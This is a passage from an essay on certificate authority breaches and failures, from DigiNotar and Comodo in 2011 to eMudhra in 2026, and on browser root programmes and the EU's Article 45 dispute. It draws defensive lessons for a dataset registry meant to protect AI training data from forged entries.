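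The investigators counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. The count only roughly indicates how many people were affected, since several may share an address and one person may use several. The attackers could have read these users' messages and collected their Google passwords, and revoking the certificate did not undo that.

Nobody could establish which certificates the intruder had issued at DigiNotar. The investigators identified 531 fraudulent certificates but described their list as incomplete. The intruder had compromised all eight servers that managed certificates. DigiNotar kept its logs on those servers, and someone had tampered with the logs, so a lack of suspicious entries could not rule out further fraudulent certificates. Some fraudulent certificates might also have carried the same serial numbers and dates as genuine ones. The only safe course was to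 stop trusting anything the affected systems had signed.

On 3 September the Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar, and most browser makers that had not already done so followed. A court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Organisations that depended on its certificates needed longer to replace them. DigiNotar's government certificates remained valid until 28 September and many others until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept some after that, with extra precautions.

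### Comodo's partner

Comodo, a much larger authority, was breached three months before DigiNotar. Comodo let partner companies check applicants on its behalf, and on 15 March 2011 an attacker used one partner's account to order nine certificates for well-known sites, including Google, Yahoo and Skype.

Comodo's *Report of incident on 15-MAR-2011* (2011) stresses that the attacker did not compromise Comodo's own systems or keys. That made little difference to the affected websites, because browsers could not distinguish certificates approved by a deceived partner from any others. But Comodo detected the fraud almost immediately through its own checks, revoked all nine certificates and alerted the main browser makers. The attacker definitely received one of the certificates, and Comodo saw no attempt to use any of them after revoking them. The DigiNotar investigators later found a signature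 on one of that company's servers that had also appeared after the Comodo breach.

Mozilla's *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011) describes how Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, responded. Mozilla heard from Comodo on the evening of 16 March, and on 22 March it released versions of Firefox that blocked the certificates. It kept quiet until then, partly because it feared that attackers would block the updates. It later said it should have told users sooner.

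Mozilla had few good alternatives to blocking the certificates one by one. Removing Comodo would have broken a significant part of the web. Mozilla could not block only the careless partner, because Comodo had signed these certificates directly with its root instead of giving each partner a separate intermediate certificate. Mozilla asked Comodo to start using separate intermediates.

Comodo survived, and its certificate business, now called Sectigo, is one of the largest in the world. Comodo had detected its breach quickly and been honest with browser makers, which were good reasons to treat it more leniently than DigiNotar. But its size also protected it, and readers of Mozilla's post complained that Comodo had become too big to fail.

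### Public logs and gradual removal

DigiNotar's failure led to Certificate Transparency, a system in which authorities record certificates in public logs. Most major browsers now reject a website's certificate unless it comes with proof that it is in the logs, and Chrome has required this of new certificates since 2018. An authority can still issue a fraudulent certificate, but to fool one of these browsers, an attacker must first have it logged, which lets the domain's owner find it.

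Browser makers also became more willing to remove large authorities. On 19 January 2017 someone posted to a Mozilla discussion group about questionable certificates from Symantec, whose brands included VeriSign, the authority Szabo had complained about. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) reports that Symantec had let several organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that those organisations had deficient security.

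Chrome's developers proposed to begin removing trust in Symantec's certificates in August 2017. After months of debate, they settled on a schedule that Google described as significantly later. Chrome rejected Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018, apart from a small number issued by independently run authorities. Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to DigiCert, another authority. The process took 21 months from the first public message, and users relied on Symantec's old systems for much of that time.

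The removal of Entrust was easier on website owners. In Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024), the Chrome team described six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, but no break-in. It announced on 27 June 2024 that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates issued after 31 October, and later moved the cutoff to 11 November. Older certificates would work until they expired. Chrome enforces such cutoffs using timestamps from the logs, so an authority can't evade them by backdating new certificates. In *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* (2024), Entrust's Todd Wilkinson called the decision disappointing and said the company was committed to improvement.

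### Twelve certificates that Cloudflare overlooked

Millions of devices look up domain names through Cloudflare's public service at the internet address 1.1.1.1. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina, a small Croatian certificate authority, issued 12 certificates for that address without Cloudflare's permission. Fina said they were for internal testing and that someone had entered the wrong address. It revoked five within about half an hour, but others stayed valid for between nine days and more than three months.

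All 12 certificates were in the public logs. Cloudflare operates logs and sells a service that watches them for its customers, yet it did not notice the certificates until outsiders discussed them online in September 2025. Cloudflare admits that its alerts did not cover certificates for IP addresses, that it lacked filters to make the many alerts manageable, and that it had therefore left alerts off for some of its domains. It also mishandled the first two reports that outsiders sent.

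Cloudflare found no evidence of misuse, but it could not confirm that Fina had destroyed the secret keys, as Fina said it had. The discovery also involved some luck, because most software that uses services like 1.1.1.1 does not require proof of logging. The certificates could have worked there even if Fina had not logged them.

Microsoft's root store included Fina, but Chrome's, Apple's and Mozilla's did not. Unmitigated Risk criticises Microsoft for trusting an authority with only about 201 unexpired certificates, and argues that careless authorities of this size create far more risk than they are worth. The logs also helped to expose a case the same blog had described earlier, in which ICP-Brasil, a Brazilian authority, announced in August 2024 that it would stop issuing website certificates and then issued one for google.com in November.

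### Two authorities that Chrome had not approved

A cross-certificate extends trust from one authority's root to another root. In April 2025 the Japanese authority SECOM issued one from a root that Chrome trusted to a root that Chrome did not trust. Two authorities run by another company, Japan Registry Services, were already certified under the second root, so Chrome began to trust them as well.

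Chrome's policy required SECOM to get approval first. SECOM reported in August 2026 that it had asked Google about the plan in December 2024 but had not mentioned the two outside authorities. Google understood that SECOM owned everything involved and replied that no formal notice was necessary. Google discovered the omission in a review 16 months after SECOM issued the cross-certificate. By then the two authorities had issued nearly 54,000 certificates that Chrome would accept.

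SECOM found no wrongly issued certificates, and Chrome had previously approved other authorities run by the same company. SECOM let both authorities continue and filed the missing notice afterwards. The case is still a warning for anyone who keeps an allowlist. A registrar that approves a collection combining other people's data may also be approving suppliers it has never examined, including some that join later.

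### Faulty keys at eMudhra

In October 2026 an outside researcher called Wayne proved that he could sign messages with the secret keys of eight intermediate certificates from eMudhra, an Indian certificate authority. According to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a public notice about the incident, eMudhra had generated the keys incorrectly in April 2025. For 18 months, anyone who noticed the fault could have impersonated any website to software that trusted eMudhra. The certificates were public throughout, and eMudhra's controls evidently did not catch the fault.

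Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates on 17 October, the day Wayne reported them. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October. The logs contained no certificates signed with the faulty keys, and browsers that require logging would have rejected any unlogged forgery. According to the notice, attackers had therefore not fooled those browsers. Nobody could give DigiNotar's users that assurance, because the only records were on the servers the intruder controlled.

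Much other software doesn't check the logs or receive lists of blocked certificates. In the blog post *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise*, Tsai (2026) quotes Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who expected "a very, very long tail" of forgotten machines and unmaintained programs. Apple warned that some command-line tools on its computers would ignore the block until a later update. eMudhra decided to leave the global market for website certificates, according to Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026). Mozilla's public incident record was still open on 10 November.

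Also in October, Google reported that attackers had hijacked three country-code domain endings and obtained counterfeit certificates for major services (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Google says counterfeit TLS certificates of major services stolen by hackers*). If the attackers used the hijacked endings to pass the usual checks, the certificate authorities may have followed their procedures correctly. As with the old .mobi server, an authority's check is only as reliable as the domain records it depends on.

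### How long each failure lasted

| Case | Time before the alarm | Who raised it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comodo, 2011 | Hours | Comodo | Firefox blocked the certificates within 7 days; Comodo kept its place |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | 9 days inside the company, 49 days in public | DigiNotar, then a Gmail user | Most browsers removed it within about a week of the public alarm |
| Symantec, 2017 | Unclear, probably years | A member of a public discussion group | Chrome completed the removal after 21 months |
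| Entrust, 2024 | Repeated failures over six years | Public incident reports | Chrome rejected new certificates 4½ months after its announcement |
| Fina, 2025 | About 18 months | Outsiders | Fina revoked the last certificates within 3 days |
| SECOM, 2026 | 16 months | Google | SECOM gave the missing notice; the authorities continued |
| eMudhra, 2026 | 18 months | An outside researcher | Major browsers blocked the certificates within 3 days |

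The times in the second column are measured from the first bad certificate, or from the creation of the faulty keys. Blocking a known bad certificate now takes days or hours. Removing an authority takes much longer if many websites depend on it, which is why DigiNotar was removed in about a week and Symantec took almost two years. A dataset registrar that most AI developers relied on would probably be as hard to remove as Symantec.

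The apparent slowdown in detection since browsers began to require logging is misleading. The DigiNotar attack affected hundreds of thousands of people and set off a visible warning. The three most recent failures have no known victims, and some might never have been found without public records. As Unmitigated Risk points out, there is also no way to count the attackers the logs deterred.

### The power of the root programmes

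These reforms gave browser makers more control over certificate authorities. Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft run the four main root programmes, so they decide which authorities most people's devices trust. An authority that loses their approval loses most of its business.

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) lets Google act "at its sole discretion". From 15 September 2027, Chrome will accept no more than two root certificates from each authority, apart from any it is already phasing out. Google says the limit reduces opportunities for attack, since a stolen root key is dangerous even if its owner seldom uses it. Authorities with more than two roots had to submit plans for the extra ones by June 2026.

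DigiCert, which issued about 22% of the certificates in the 2025 figures, scheduled all its brands to move to two newer roots on 12 November 2026, mainly to meet Chrome's limit (DigiCert, 2026). Most of its customers did not have to do anything, but those whose systems depend on a particular older root had to change those systems or arrange an exception.

Authorities do have some influence. According to Google's *Chrome Root Program CA/Browser Forum F2F 64* (2025), 19 of them sent 98 comments on an earlier version of the policy, which led to changes and a second round of consultation. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* adds that feedback helped extend a proposed limit on the age of roots from 7 years to 15. Companies can also set Chrome to trust additional authorities on their own machines. But Google makes the final decision for everyone who keeps the default settings. It also sets rules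 for its competitors, because it runs its own certificate authority, which issued nearly 9% of the certificates in the 2025 figures.

Critics disagree about whether root programmes use this power too freely or too little. Unmitigated Risk notes that browser makers rejected DarkMatter, a company linked to the United Arab Emirates government, despite its clean record as an authority, but kept trusting government-linked authorities with documented failures. It also argues that Microsoft should be stricter. Having several programmes at least limits the damage from one bad decision, because Microsoft's trust in Fina did not extend to people using Chrome or Firefox.

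### The dispute over Article 45

The European Union has tried to limit this power by law. Its eIDAS regulation on electronic identity creates a type of certificate that identifies the person or organisation behind a website. Issuers need approval from an EU member state. Article 45, as revised in 2024, requires browsers to recognise these certificates and display the identity information clearly.

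Supporters argue that people should be able to see who runs a website, and that publicly supervised authorities are suited to judge this. They also object to a few companies, most of them American, deciding alone whether a certificate valid under European law has any practical effect. The final regulation states that the duty does not affect browser makers' freedom to choose how they secure websites and encrypt traffic. A related article lets browser makers act against a particular certificate if they have substantiated security concerns, but they must notify the authorities. If the national supervisor investigates and leaves the certificate's status unchanged, it can ask the browser maker to lift its measures.

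Opponents fear that this final step gives a government the last word on an authority it has approved. Unmitigated Risk argues that the law forces browsers to trust weak authorities, and that many of the auditors meant to supervise them know little about certificates. Fina's case supports this concern, because the EU's trust system had accepted that authority. A government that wanted to spy on its citizens might also be reluctant to withdraw approval from an authority that was helping it.

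The DigiNotar case partly supports both sides. The Dutch government withdrew its trust at about the same time as most browser makers, which shows that a state can act quickly. But Chrome exposed the attack only because Google was free to add a check that the standard rules did not require. The dispute would matter much less if browsers could display the identity information without relying on the same certificate to secure the connection. Browser makers were seeking such a separation in 2025. Without it, a law that slowed the removal of a compromised authority would be dangerous.

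### Repairs a dataset registry could copy

Training software could refuse any entry that is missing from a public log, as browsers do with certificates. If a registrar then discovered that someone had stolen its signing key, it could compare the log with its own backup records to find any entries it had not made. If there were none, every developer who enforced the rule could be confident that they had not trained on a forged entry. The registrar would need to keep those records on separate systems, which DigiNotar did not do.

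The registrar could also give each partner that checks sources a separate key, as Mozilla asked Comodo to do with intermediate certificates. Developers could then reject only the sources that a careless partner had approved. They could also adapt Chrome's extra check on Google certificates by obtaining hashes directly from a few important publishers and comparing them with those in the registry. A difference would reveal a problem, though not always an attack, without relying on the registrar to report it.

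A cutoff date would be less effective for a dataset because web pages in it do not expire. Chrome could leave Entrust's existing certificates alone because they would soon expire. The maximum certificate lifetime has been 200 days since March 2026 and will fall to 47 days in March 2029. If investigators could not establish when an intruder first entered the registrar's systems, developers would have to check or discard everything the registrar had approved, just as browsers had to reject all of DigiNotar's certificates.

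### After a model has trained on the data

Apple blocked eMudhra's certificates through an automatic update to its devices, which protected most of their software at the next connection. No similar update can remove a document's influence from a trained model, so the only sure repair is to delete the document and retrain.

Developers can sometimes avoid retraining from the beginning. A developer who runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it and go back to an earlier one, if the earlier one wasn't trained on the same bad data. A developer who saved versions during training and recorded the order of the data could restart from just before the bad documents appeared, though this saves little retraining if they appeared early. If people have downloaded the model, many copies will stay in use for years, like the forgotten machines that still trust eMudhra.

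Delays like those in the table would harm AI developers. If 20 developers used the same registry and each trained a new model every six months, a failure that went unnoticed for 18 months, as one did at eMudhra, could affect 60 models. A log would help identify those models, but each developer would have to repair its own.

A three-day wait like Dependabot's would catch very obvious problems with new entries, but even a one-year wait would have missed the faults at SECOM and eMudhra. Waiting 18 months would leave the training data badly out of date, so a developer would do better to pay people to inspect new entries during a much shorter wait.
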